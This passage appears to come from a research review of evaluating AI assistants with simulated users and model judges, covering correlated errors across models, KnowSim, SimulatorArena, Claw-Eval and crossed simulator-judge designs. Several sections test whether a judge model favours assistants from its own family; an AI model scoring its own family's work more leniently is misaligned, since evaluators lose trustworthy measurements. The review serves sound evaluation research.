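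Rao and Callison-Burch took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with graded scales and checked the three language models' answers to the same items. The language models had given the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of cases, compared with 50.3% expected from how often they gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human rating. They had repeated the Decider's errors in 86.5% of cases, compared with an expected 47.9%. Larger models from the same three developers repeated almost as many of the errors, 94.8% for Jev and 79.8% for the Decider.

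This overlap limits what a second judge can add. Sending a decision model's uncertain verdicts to one of the three language models saved money, but it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the results.

Many of these errors are disputable too, since human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had several human ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. In that case, every judge would fail for the same reason, because none of them knew those conventions. The informativeness problem is similar because the judges don't know parents' actual beliefs.

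Essays by English learners were an exception. On these, the Decider matched the human rating 51% of the time, about as often as one rater matched the others, while the three language models matched it 14% to 30% of the time. The models also repeated the Decider's confident errors on these essays no more often than expected. Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain this exception, but it shows that a second model can have different weaknesses, and that an evaluator needs human ratings to recognise such a model.

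### From sentences to users' beliefs

Kohli's figures may not apply to simulated users, because they come from models older than today's leading ones and from a different task. A judge comparing two sentences has everything it needs in the text, but a model simulating a parent has to guess at beliefs the text doesn't contain. Models could overlap less on beliefs if each guesses in its own way, or more if they all rely on the same public text.

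Survey prediction is a closer test, and there the models' errors overlap heavily. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had sixteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, estimate what share of a population would choose each answer to 961 survey questions. A model is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. The best model was worth 23 respondents, and the best combination of models was worth 25. The combination would have been worth 207 if the models' errors had been unrelated. On 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after the models' training had ended, the best model was worth 49 respondents and all sixteen combined were worth 50.

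Bang and colleagues also ran four of the models twice, which gives a baseline for comparing developers. Errors from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.92 to 0.96, while errors from GPT and Claude models of similar strength correlated at 0.68 to 0.81. Using a model from a second developer therefore removes some of the overlap in errors but leaves most of it. When the strongest model's estimate of a share was off by more than five percentage points, the second strongest erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

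In a smaller test, closer to the task of judging replies, twelve models predicted how people's preferences would divide among four candidate replies to a prompt. The best model was equivalent to 14.3 human annotators, and all twelve combined were equivalent to 15.8.

Different models also make similar errors when they state probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reported correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, versus a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

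These correlations are not directly comparable with Kohli's 0.39, because they measure the size and direction of numerical errors, while Kohli's is based on whether each judge is right or wrong. Bang and colleagues' questions also concern the opinions of whole populations, often about politics, and none of these experiments had a judge check a card describing one user. Kohli's figure of 2.18 votes should not be applied beyond Kohli's tasks. The general finding that models make correlated errors does seem to apply to beliefs about users, and there a correlation of 0.39 looks more likely to be too low than too high.

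A list of what a parent knows is an open-ended answer, which gives another reason to expect this. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often 67 models all failed on the same question, which limits any scheme that chooses among their answers. This almost never happened on multiple-choice questions, but it did happen when the same graduate-level science questions required a free answer. On such open-ended tasks, correlations between pairs of models understated the rate of these shared failures by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

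### Shared errors that leave no contradiction

Disagreement between models can still be useful to an evaluator. In Zerhoudi's survey experiment, if the 20% of country comparisons on which six models disagreed most had been referred to people, the rate of invalid estimates among the rest would have fallen from 63.7% to 54.8%, counting only the cases that the data could settle. Of all the estimates that passed, 24% were within ten percentage points of the human answer, 25% were further off, and the data could not settle the other 51%.

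Gorbett and colleagues examined what else an evaluator can detect without human labels. They asked 15 open models (1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters) to judge whether fixed claims were true or false, and studied the cases in which two models accepted the same false claim.

Their formula shows why using models from different developers helps so little. In the invented example, halving the correlation lowers the joint error rate from 10.2% to 7.1%, but halving both models' error rates lowers it to 4.5%. The measurements fit this. With one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activations, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but the cross-family pairs still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second method, the cross-family pairs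 did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. The share of false claims jointly accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so it is hard to predict how a particular pair will behave from who developed the models.

Gorbett and colleagues looked for shared errors without labels by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models accept both, they share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true.

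But a model can also accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. When two models flip the same pair, neither contradicts itself or the other, so their answers look the same as agreement on the truth. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the researchers found that contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. In the rest, at least one of the two models had flipped the pair.

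Shared errors are harder to detect when models are consistent. The classifiers that read verdicts from activations were trained on both claims in each pair, so they seldom contradicted themselves. They shared fewer errors than the models' own answers did because they were more accurate. But on three of the four datasets, contradictions exposed only 5% to 39% of the shared errors. Shared errors may also be hard to detect in current models if they contradict themselves less than the models in this experiment, which answered in one word with their reasoning switched off.

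The error about the retraction is a flip. The simulator and the judge both return yes when asked whether the worried parent has heard of the retraction, and no when asked whether the parent has never heard of it. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the verdicts alone can distinguish this case from one in which both models are right, because swapping which claim is true changes nothing the evaluator can observe.

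## Do the scores track what people learn?

Finding an error that the simulator and judge share requires outside evidence, ideally tests of what people learn, but researchers rarely run such tests. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring by language models. Of these, 76 assessed at least the quality of the teaching, but only ten measured whether people learned, and one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the studies that didn't measure learning never claimed to show it, so the low count isn't a failure rate.

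KnowSim, which Lee and colleagues published in August 2026, includes before-and-after tests of real people. It uses one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, both to simulate the user and to label how well each reply taught each concept.

### How KnowSim turns a conversation into a score

| Step | What happens | Does a model's judgement decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept graph | GPT-5.2 splits a reference answer into roughly 10 to 30 concepts and marks which ones a person must grasp before others | Yes, once per question |
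| Starting knowledge | A program gives each concept a level, using fixed shares for novices, intermediates and advanced users | No |
| User's message | Gemini 3 Flash writes it to fit the current levels | Yes |
| Teaching labels | Gemini 3 Flash reads the assistant's reply next to the reference answer and labels each concept well explained, shallow or not mentioned | Yes |
| Update | Fixed rules raise the levels | No |
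| Knowledge gain | A program adds up the levels gained | No |

The levels are 0 (unaware), 1 (struggling), 2 (partial) and 3 (well known). A novice starts out unaware of 50% of the concepts and knows 10% well, while an advanced user starts out knowing 80% well. A good explanation raises a concept by one level, but a shallow mention does so only if the user was unaware of the concept. A concept can't reach the upper levels until the user understands its prerequisites. Users never forget anything.

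Replies that cover too much at once have a weaker effect. The program adds up a load L for the concepts in play and compares it with a capacity τ, which is 55% of the number of concepts in the graph. When L exceeds τ, the program multiplies every rise by

1 / (1 + ((L − τ) / τ)²).

With 14 concepts, the capacity is 8, and each concept the user is unaware of adds 1.75 to the load. A reply that introduces ten such concepts therefore has a load of 17.5, and each concept rises by only 0.41 of a level. The remainder carries over if a later reply returns to the concept.

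This design gives the model less to decide than the set-ups described earlier. The researchers chose the shares, so Gemini doesn't have to guess what a novice knows and can't assume that every hesitant parent is aware of the retraction. The researchers' shares could also be wrong about real novices. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that estimating one person's starting knowledge from an open conversation is still difficult.

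The teaching labels can introduce circularity. Unless it lacks the prerequisites or is overloaded, a simulated user learns whatever Gemini has labelled well explained. A real person may not follow an explanation that looks excellent. If Gemini overrates a certain style of explanation, the simulated user will learn from that style every time, and nothing inside the system will show the mistake.

The fixed rules also cause problems. For a concept the user is unaware of, a passing mention scores as much as a good explanation, at least in the first reply. Gemini is instructed to label a factually wrong explanation as shallow at best, but a shallow mention still counts toward the score. If a reply falsely told the worried parent that the journal had retracted the MMR study under political pressure, the parent could still rise from "unaware" to "struggling" on the retraction. Scores also can't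 fall below zero, so a reply that leaves someone worse informed does no worse than one that teaches nothing.

### What the human data support

Lee and colleagues ran four experiments with about 60 people each. Two used difficult competition mathematics, and two used questions from professional fields such as psychology and education. In each pair, one experiment compared three teaching styles on a single model: adapting to the user, explaining comprehensively, and asking Socratic questions. The other compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro under the same simple instructions.

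Each participant had three conversations, one per style or model, for a total of 705. After each conversation, they rated its overall quality, how well it fitted their level and how much it overloaded them. Only the mathematics participants took a test before and after, so normalised test gains are available only for them.

The researchers then compared every pair of styles or models at each knowledge level to check whether the simulated results differed in the same direction as the human ones. They left out pairs whose human results barely differed. Guessing would get the direction right half the time.

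| Experiment | Same direction | Share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, teaching styles | 13 of 17 | 76% | .025 |
| Mathematics, assistant models | 14 of 20 | 70% | .058 |
| Professional questions, teaching styles | 16 of 20 | 80% | .006 |
| Professional questions, assistant models | 10 of 15 | 67% | .151 |
| *All mathematics* | *27 of 37* | *73%* | *.003* |
| *All professional questions* | *26 of 35* | *74%* | *.003* |

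The p-values make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is because they are calculated as if each comparison were a separate coin toss. But if style A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Several measures also come from the same conversations.

Agreement depended heavily on the user's level. In mathematics, it was 13 out of 13 for novices and 50% for intermediates, which is no better than guessing. For intermediate and advanced users combined, it was 14 out of 24. On professional questions, agreement was 83% for novices, 80% for intermediates and 62% for advanced users. Lee and colleagues suggest that novices judge a conversation mainly by whether they understood it, while people who know more also care about things the simulator doesn't model.

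The results for assistant models matter most for a leaderboard, and neither is significant alone. Combined, they are 24 out of 35, which would pass the same test (p = .02), so there is probably some signal. Lee and colleagues also rank nine assistants and conclude that the best one depends on the user's level. DeepSeek V4, for example, produces the largest knowledge gain in simulated novices, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the largest in simulated advanced users. That conclusion requires comparisons between models to hold within each level, but the 35 human comparisons are spread over three levels, two subjects and up to four measures. The advanced ranking is especially fragile because those simulated users have so little left to learn that the nine assistants' average gains all lie between 0.3 and 0.7 levels.

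There is even less data on whether simulated and human learning agree. In 75% of mathematics comparisons, the difference in knowledge gain had the same direction for people and simulated users. The totals for the other measures imply that there were at most 12 of these comparisons, and nine out of 12 would not be significant. Across 18 group averages, the rank correlation between simulated and human gains was 0.45 (p = .061). The simulator may not be the cause of this weak agreement, because people's own gains were small and noisy. Their group averages ranged from −0.15 to 0.17, with standard deviations of 0.33 or more, and would be hard to match even with an accurate simulator.

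At least 60 of the 72 comparisons behind the 73–74% figure therefore concern ratings, not learning. The figure supports using KnowSim to predict which teaching style novices will rate more highly, but it is much weaker evidence of which assistant will teach them more.

It also gives little evidence on whether Gemini should be both the user and the labeller. Lee and colleagues report no run with another model in either role, and the three simpler simulators they used for comparison also ran on Gemini 3 Flash. They took more care over a separate rating of overall quality, choosing Claude Sonnet 4.6 from three candidates after checking for self-preference. On that rating, KnowSim matched people in 77% of 22 comparisons, just one comparison more than the best of the simpler simulators (73%), which had a fixed profile and never updated its knowledge.

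Gemini's labels don't obviously favour Gemini models. Among the nine assistants ranked by knowledge gain, Gemini 3.1 Flash came second and Gemini 3.1 Pro sixth. Without labels from another source, though, nobody can tell whether those ranks are too high.

### Simulated users who ask about everything

Lee and colleagues also compared which concepts came up in 202 of the mathematics conversations and in simulated versions of them, using GPT-4.1-nano to tag both sets in the same way. Simulated users engaged with 71–78% of the concepts in the graph, compared with 48–56% for real people. Simulated users tend to ask about a concept once they have its prerequisites, whereas real people skip concepts they find irrelevant. The prompt probably encourages simulated users to do this by listing the concepts they are ready to learn.

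This can distort a ranking even if every label is correct, because knowledge gain counts every concept in the graph equally. Suppose the graph for the worried parent includes how journals retract papers, how researchers estimate vaccine risks and how long immunity lasts. The simulated parent works through all of it, so an assistant that explains journal procedures well earns a high score, even though the real parent asks whether to delay the dose and leaves after getting an answer.

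### High ratings do not mean high gains

The mathematics participants in Lee and colleagues' study both rated their conversations and took tests. Those who gave higher overall quality ratings tended to learn less, with a rank correlation of −0.27 between rating and tested gain across 123 participants (p = .003). A judge that reproduced these ratings perfectly would therefore have a slight tendency to score conversations higher when people learned less from them.

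Ratings and learning were negatively correlated partly because people who already knew a lot gave higher ratings and had less room to improve. But the correlation was also negative among novices (−0.21) and intermediates (−0.36), although only the intermediate figure was significant. Among advanced users it was close to zero (−0.06). These figures show that a high rating is no evidence of learning, but they compare people rather than assistants, so they don't show that the best-liked assistant taught least.

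A much larger experiment shows a similar gap between experts' opinions of teaching and its results. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Participants took a test, spent an hour either working with one of 13 AI tutors or a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test with new questions. The AI tutors raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did, and their average gain was within a percentage point of the human tutors'.

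Separately, 51 experienced tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems written by the same AI models, and a set of text rules scored the conversations for good teaching habits, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. These scores differed clearly between models, and Anthropic's Opus models did especially well. Yet models that scored poorly still produced learning gains similar to those from human tutoring.

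Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed is part of the reason. In the mathematics half of the test, faster replies went with more messages from students, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains. These are only correlations, and they did not appear in the verbal half. But a judge that reads only the text of a reply cannot account for the half minute a student waited for it. The experiment may also have missed differences in learning, because it had fewer than 200 sessions per AI tutor and measured only what people could do immediately afterwards.

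Experts' criteria may not even predict what students like. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), a study of AI tutors' feedback on student work, reports that most measures of teaching quality had weak or inconsistent links to whether students called the feedback helpful. Measures of how students engaged with the feedback predicted students' judgments better. An evaluator therefore can't assume that teaching quality, satisfaction and learning will rank assistants in the same order.

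### A benchmark that validates simulators on ratings

SimulatorArena, by Dou and colleagues, contains 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. In about half, the assistant tutored the person in mathematics, and in the other half it helped them write a document. Participants rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the same users in new conversations and also rated the assistants.

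With the best user profiles, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing. These figures compare 27 group averages per task, such as one assistant's average rating on problems of one difficulty. For single conversations, the correlations were about 0.36 and 0.33. When the same simulators ranked the nine assistants, as a leaderboard would, the correlation was 0.88 for tutoring but only 0.37 for writing. The low writing figure is partly unavoidable because people gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so their order is mostly noise.

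The profiles may make the agreement look better than it would be in ordinary use. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the conversation that the person later rated, and included details such as how the person expressed frustration or enthusiasm. If the real assistant was frustrating, the simulated user may have a frustrated profile, which may lead the judge to give a low rating. An evaluator testing a new assistant doesn't have this information.

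Unlike Lee and colleagues, Dou and colleagues tried other models as the simulated user while keeping GPT-4o as the judge. In tutoring, the correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.65 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.77 with GPT-4o. In writing, the highest correlation was 0.74, with Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also looked for self-preference in the judge and found none. GPT-4o gave its own tutoring the highest average rating, but three other judges and the participants also rated GPT-4o's tutoring highest.

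None of this tests learning, because the tutoring participants took no test beforehand and an assistant can produce a correct final answer by giving it away. Still, the answers they submitted show that ratings can differ widely from results. Phi-3 medium, a small Microsoft model, had the highest share of users with a correct answer (79%) but the second-lowest average rating (5.67), so a simulator that matched the ratings exactly would have ranked it near the bottom. GPT-4o had nearly the same share (78%) and the highest rating (8.41). Across all nine assistants, the rank correlation between rating and correct answers is only about 0.3. The comparison is rough, because participants chose their own problems and Phi-3 medium had only 33 conversations.

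### When the judge also wrote the reference answer

KnowSim and SimulatorArena at least start from reference answers or conversations that exist independently of the judge. In *Bridging Information Gaps with Comprehensive Answers*, by Liu, Kang and colleagues (2025), one model also supplied the standard. They wanted small models to ask better follow-up questions after reading an explanation from a Reddit forum. GPT-4 wrote a "comprehensive answer" to each original question, listed what the forum's answer had left out, and used these gaps to write more than 25,000 training questions.

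GPT-4 then judged the small models' questions, counting a question as informative if the comprehensive answer could resolve it and the forum's answer could not. Informativeness here means asking for relevant new information, and GPT-4 determined what was relevant when it wrote the comprehensive answer. A model trained on GPT-4's judgments of what is missing will naturally do well when GPT-4 checks whether its questions address those gaps.

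Liu and colleagues also asked people to rate how much new information each question would bring out, from 0 to 3.

| Training data | Questions GPT-4 judged informative | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original human questions | 25.2% | 0.78 |
| Same number of GPT-4 questions | 36.2% | 1.45 |
| Human and GPT-4 questions together | 34.9% | 1.30 |

People and GPT-4 ranked the three models in the same order, and people clearly preferred the models trained on GPT-4's questions. The training did help, so the circular score was not meaningless. But agreement on the order of three models is weak evidence, since a random order would match one time in six.

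GPT-4's judgments of individual questions agreed poorly with people's ratings. People gave an average of 1.29 to the questions that GPT-4 judged informative and 1.07 to the rest. The difference is statistically significant (p = .0011) but small, with a Cohen's d of 0.215, so the averages are about a fifth of a standard deviation apart. If the ratings followed a bell curve, people would rate a question that GPT-4 judged informative above one from the rest about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

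As with KnowledgeGain's simulated reader, the averages may be good enough to separate systems that differ a lot, but they don't justify using the score to choose between two replies to one parent. Training an assistant on such scores would mean making that choice thousands of times. Lee and colleagues still propose KnowSim as a possible training signal, though they warn that it "should not be used as a substitute for human studies".

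## Does a second model break the loop?

When one model fills both roles, as Gemini did in KnowSim, the easiest way to check for a problem is to bring in another developer's model, which needs no human participants. The role the new model takes determines what an evaluator can learn.

An evaluator can change only the judge, change only the simulator, change both together, or pair every simulator with every judge. Only the last option, called a crossed design, isolates the extra score that arises when the simulator and judge are related.

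### What each swap can detect

Suppose an evaluator rates the novelty of one assistant's replies from 0 to 100, using models from two families, A and B. A simple model of the average score with simulator s and judge j is

score(s, j) = m + uₛ + vⱼ + d · (1 if s and j share a family, otherwise 0).

Here m is the assistant's general level, uₛ is how far simulator s raises or lowers scores (for example, by playing users who know less), vⱼ is judge j's leniency, and d is the bonus for a shared family. In this invented example, m is 50, simulator B adds 5, judge B subtracts 8, and d is 6.

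| Invented example | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 56 | 42 |
| Simulator B | 55 | 53 |

An evaluator who starts with family A in both roles gets a different result from each design:

| Design | Difference | What the difference contains |
|---|---|---|
| Change the judge | 56 − 42 = 14 | Judge B's strictness (8) plus the bonus (6) |
| Change the simulator | 56 − 55 = 1 | The bonus (6) minus simulator B's effect (5) |
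| Change both | 56 − 53 = 3 | Judge B's strictness (8) minus simulator B's effect (5) |
| Cross them | 54.5 − 48.5 = 6 | The bonus alone |

The crossed estimate is the average of the same-family scores minus the average of the mixed ones. Each simulator and each judge appears equally often in both averages, so their separate effects cancel. Switching both models to another family at once can't reveal the same-family bonus, because both pairings include it.

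The simpler designs are still useful. An evaluator can replace the judge to check whether the ranking of assistants depends on which model grades them, or replace the simulator to check whether it depends on how the simulated user behaves. Replacing both shows whether an assistant does better when models from its own family run the evaluation.

A bonus that is the same for every assistant doesn't change their ranking, so the evaluator should estimate d separately for each assistant. If d is 6 for one assistant and 0 for another, a same-family evaluation overstates the first assistant's lead by 6 points. A positive d doesn't show which judge is right, since a judge might understand its own family's cards better. With only two families, d could reflect a quirk of one pairing, such as judge B misreading simulator A's terse cards. Three families give nine scores to fit six unknown quantities,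 which leaves some room to check whether the simple model holds.

When simulators are crossed with judges, each simulator has to produce its users and conversations only once, because every judge can grade the same conversations. Within each pairing, the same simulator must still supply both the prior and the posterior. If a tested gain is marked with a fixed key, there is no judge, so only the simulator can vary.

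Running the same pairing again is no substitute for a second model. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating designs, points out that effects specific to one prompt and model stay the same from run to run. Adding more simulated users doesn't help either. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) isolates the part of a score that depends on which judge is paired with which assistant, and notes that only more judges can reduce it.

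### New judges for old conversations

Most published checks change only the judge, because the evaluator can reuse the existing conversations. This change alone can alter which model comes first. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants go beyond what the user asked for, had three judges grade the same responses from 50 dialogues against the same criteria. GPT-5.5 came first with GPT-5.4 as the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B came first with either Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6.

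When two judges disagree, their scores alone don't show which is right. *Agent Seer* (2026) re-scored about 380 conversations with a Qwen judge in place of a Gemini one. The Qwen judge was consistently stricter about coherence, and the paper acknowledges that neither judge can be called correct without a third judge or a human anchor. A third judge could still make the same mistakes as one of the first two.

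Replacing only the judge can also leave part of the original model's work in place. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely users matched written descriptions of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the descriptions from real people's conversations with chatbots. Models prompted to act out those descriptions produced a second set of conversations. A Gemini judge scored both sets from 0 to 1, and GPT-5.6 repeated the scoring.

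| What the description covered | Gemini judge: simulated / real | GPT-5.6 judge: simulated / real |
|---|---|---|
| Persona and goal | 0.96 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.82 |
| Cognitive profile, such as expertise | 0.90 / 0.72 | 0.86 / 0.58 |
| Summary of the whole conversation | 0.85 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.81 |

On persona and goal, the simulated users fitted the descriptions better than the people the descriptions were based on. Tennenholtz and colleagues interpret this as simulators following instructions too rigidly, and cite the GPT-5.6 scores as evidence that the Gemini judge wasn't just favouring its own family. This evidence is reasonable but limited. GPT-5.6 gave lower scores throughout, but the same group scored higher under both judges in every row. The gap on persona and goal shrank from 0.07 under Gemini to 0.03 under GPT-5.6, which is close to the margin of error, while the gap on cognitive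 profiles grew from 0.18 to 0.28.

But Gemini's descriptions stayed the same. If Gemini wrongly described a real user as an expert, that user would match the description poorly no matter which model judged, while a simulator told to act like an expert would match it well. Some of the gap may therefore reflect Gemini's mistakes about people. GPT-5.6 couldn't correct those mistakes, because its task was to compare behaviour with the description. A new judge that receives the old simulator's card about the worried parent can't correct mistakes in the card either.

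### A rule about separate families, and an exception

In *Enjoy Your Talk*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this kind of dependence. Their benchmark, EYT-Bench, has 17 assistants talk to simulated users and grades the assistants on empathy, fit with the user's persona and how human they seem. It requires the simulator, the assistant and the judge to come from different model families.

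The main experiment broke this rule by using Gemini 3.1 Pro as both the simulator and the main judge. The same model was also one of the 17 assistants. Gong and colleagues acknowledge the shared model, and argue that the two roles had different prompts, with the persona given to the simulator and the grading criteria to the judge. But both roles still relied on the same model's knowledge.

To estimate the remaining bias, the researchers had DeepSeek V4 Pro re-grade 46 dialogues covering 11 combinations of assistant and persona collection. Its average scores were 11 to 13 points lower than the original ones on a 100-point scale. They describe this as a general difference in strictness that left the assistants' ranking unchanged.

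The individual results don't fit that description. On empathy, the change ranged from −61 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to +31 for Gemini 3 Flash. Five assistants were re-graded on one persona collection. If their shifts there applied to their full results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would fall from second of the five to last. With only about four dialogues per combination, much of this could be noise, and the data don't show whether the ranking is stable.

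The Gemini judge also showed little sign of favouring Gemini. DeepSeek gave both re-graded Gemini assistants higher empathy scores than Gemini had. A separate rating of how satisfied the user would be with the outcome fell by only 1.8 points on average.

The new judge could not test a different part of the benchmark, one that comes closer to measuring informativeness. At each turn, the simulator states what the user privately wants, and the assistant scores a point if its guess matches. If Gemini, as the simulator, is wrong about what such a person would want, an assistant that makes the same mistake scores higher, whichever model is the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not seem to benefit from this, since it guessed correctly 47% of the time on one persona collection, compared with 80% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

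### The same assistant with different users

An assistant's score can depend on which model simulates the user. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, kept GPT-5.5 as the assistant on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. Across seven customer models, GPT-5.5's average success rate ranged from 64% to 80%.

Two models from the same family can also produce a difference of that size. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate differed by almost nine points between users simulated by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and users simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a check compares only one model from each family, ordinary variation between models could look like a family effect.

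Stable averages can also hide changes in individual verdicts. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) replaced GPT-6 Luna with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the simulated user for six assistants. Their average success rates changed by at most two points, but between 6.6% and 13.5% of individual verdicts flipped. Some would have flipped in a rerun with the same simulated user. Still, the flips matter more to an evaluator who trains an assistant on individual verdicts than to one who only compares averages.

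Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the simulated customers followed their instructions, which told them to wait for questions before giving details. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 94.7% of the time with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the customer. The Claude customer followed all its instructions in only 47% of conversations, compared with 74% for the GPT customer. The most common fault across all seven simulators was volunteering information too early, which made the assistant's job easier but barely affected whether it succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote and applied the criteria for this check, so the exact percentages need some caution, but the results still show that two simulators can produce the same score without both behaving as intended.

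Some findings survive a change of simulator. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that its main effect kept 95% of its size when models from three different families simulated the user. The choice of judge mattered more in that study, where the variance between judges was about 13 times the variance between two runs of the same judge.

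### Claw-Eval replaces both roles

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Claw-Eval* why using a different model as the judge is not always enough. If Claude played the user, its choices about what to reveal and when have already shaped the conversation that the new judge grades.

Their benchmark includes 38 tasks in which an assistant advises a simulated professional on subjects such as law, finance or statistics. In one, a professor of educational psychology gets an error message from a statistics program and reveals details of the study in stages as the assistant asks about them. The judge grades both the assistant's questions and its final advice. An assistant passes a task if it scores above 0.75 in all three attempts.

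Claude Opus 4.6 originally played both the user and the judge. Ye and colleagues replaced it in both roles, first with Gemini 3.1 Pro and then with GPT-5.4, and had three assistants repeat every conversation.

| Model playing user and judge | Tasks passed by Claude Opus 4.6 | Tasks passed by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tasks passed by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 65.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2% | 57.9% | 55.3% |
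| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 34.2% | 47.4% |

Claude came first every time, and its lead was no larger when it ran the evaluation itself. It led by 2.6 points with Claude as evaluator, 2.6 with GPT-5.4 and 5.3 with Gemini. Ye and colleagues conclude that favouritism doesn't explain Claude's first place, but they report effects in opposite directions for the other two families. With GPT-5.4 as user and judge, the GPT-5.4 assistant's score fell by 13.1 points, while the other two fell by 25.0 on average. With Gemini in both roles, the Gemini assistant's score fell by 7.9 points and the others by 5.2 each.

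These differences look much smaller when counted in tasks. With 38 tasks, each is worth 2.6 points, so Claude's lead in two of the three settings is a single task, as is the Gemini effect. The GPT-5.4 assistant lost five tasks when its own model took over, compared with seven for Claude and twelve for Gemini, so most of its apparent advantage comes from Gemini's unusually large fall. Claude's first place also depends on the measure, since Gemini had a slightly higher average score in the original setting, 80.2 to 79.6.

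The averaging method from the invented example also works here, with assistants in place of simulators. Assistants passed 57.9% of tasks on average when their own model ran the evaluation and 54.8% when another model did. The own-family bonus is about three points, or roughly one task. This is mild evidence against a large bias, but not against a small one.

The test can't measure the dependence between simulator and judge, because one model played both roles in every setting. Ye and colleagues could have measured it without new conversations by having each of the three models grade the conversations simulated by the other two. Those grades would also have shown whether scores fell so far under GPT-5.4 because it simulated a less forthcoming user, judged more strictly, or both.

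Claw-Eval also measures success at a task, not informativeness. The instructions describe the simulated professor's situation, including the misconceptions the assistant should uncover, so the simulator has little to infer. An evaluation of what a worried parent would learn depends much more on the simulator's assumptions about people.

### One pairing short of an answer

Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, came closer to a crossed design. They simulated customers who wanted help with shopping and payment accounts, and a judge decided whether the assistant had achieved each customer's goal. They tested five assistants with three of the four possible pairings of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the average rates of success across the assistants:

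| | GPT-5 as judge | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as simulator | 75.3% | 65.9% |
| Gemini as simulator | not reported | 74.1% |

The five assistants finished in the same order every time, which is good evidence that this ranking doesn't depend on one model. The results don't rule out circular bias from using a single model family, although Chuang and colleagues say they do. The mixed pairing scored eight to nine points below both same-family pairings, as we would expect if pairing models from the same family raised scores.

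Testing the missing pairing, a Gemini simulator with a GPT-5 judge, would have shown whether using the same model in both roles adds a bonus. If that pairing had averaged about 83.5%, there would be no bonus, and the differences would come entirely from Gemini being a stricter judge and an easier simulated user. If it had averaged about 66%, like the other mixed pairing, the bonus would be nearly nine points.

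### Letting judges take turns

Even without measuring the bonus, an evaluator can reduce the influence of any one judge. Having several judges grade every reply multiplies the cost, so in *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) have them take turns. Judge 1 grades one reply, judge 2 the next, and so on until the cycle starts again. Each reply gets only one grade, so the cost is the same as with a single judge.

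The method relies on an additive model like the one above, in which a score is the assistant's average from the whole panel, plus effects for the question (α), the reply (β) and the judge (γ), plus leftover noise (ε). The judge effects sum to zero across the panel by definition, so they cancel if every judge grades equally often.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Five models answered the questions and also served as the judges. In the table, n is the number of questions and B is the number of grades per question, which is five for every strategy. The variance leaves out the effect of the questions, which is the same across strategies.

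| Strategy | Variance of an assistant's score | Top assistant differs from the full panel's choice |
|---|---|---|
| One judge throughout | σγ² + (σβ² + σε²) / nB | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each reply | (σβ² + σγ² + σε²) / nB | 32.8% |
| All five judges on one reply | (5σβ² + σε²) / nB | 27.2% |
| Judges in rotation | (σβ² + σε²) / nB | 20.0% |

When one judge gives every grade, extra grades don't average out that judge's effect on the scores. At 50 grades per question, a single judge picked a different winner from the panel about half the time, while rotating among judges did so in 0.2% of runs. Having all five judges grade each reply removes the judge effect, but the same number of grades then covers fewer replies. The advantage of rotation depends on the benchmark. On MindEval, which simulates therapy sessions, all three strategies with several judges picked the panel's winner every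 time.

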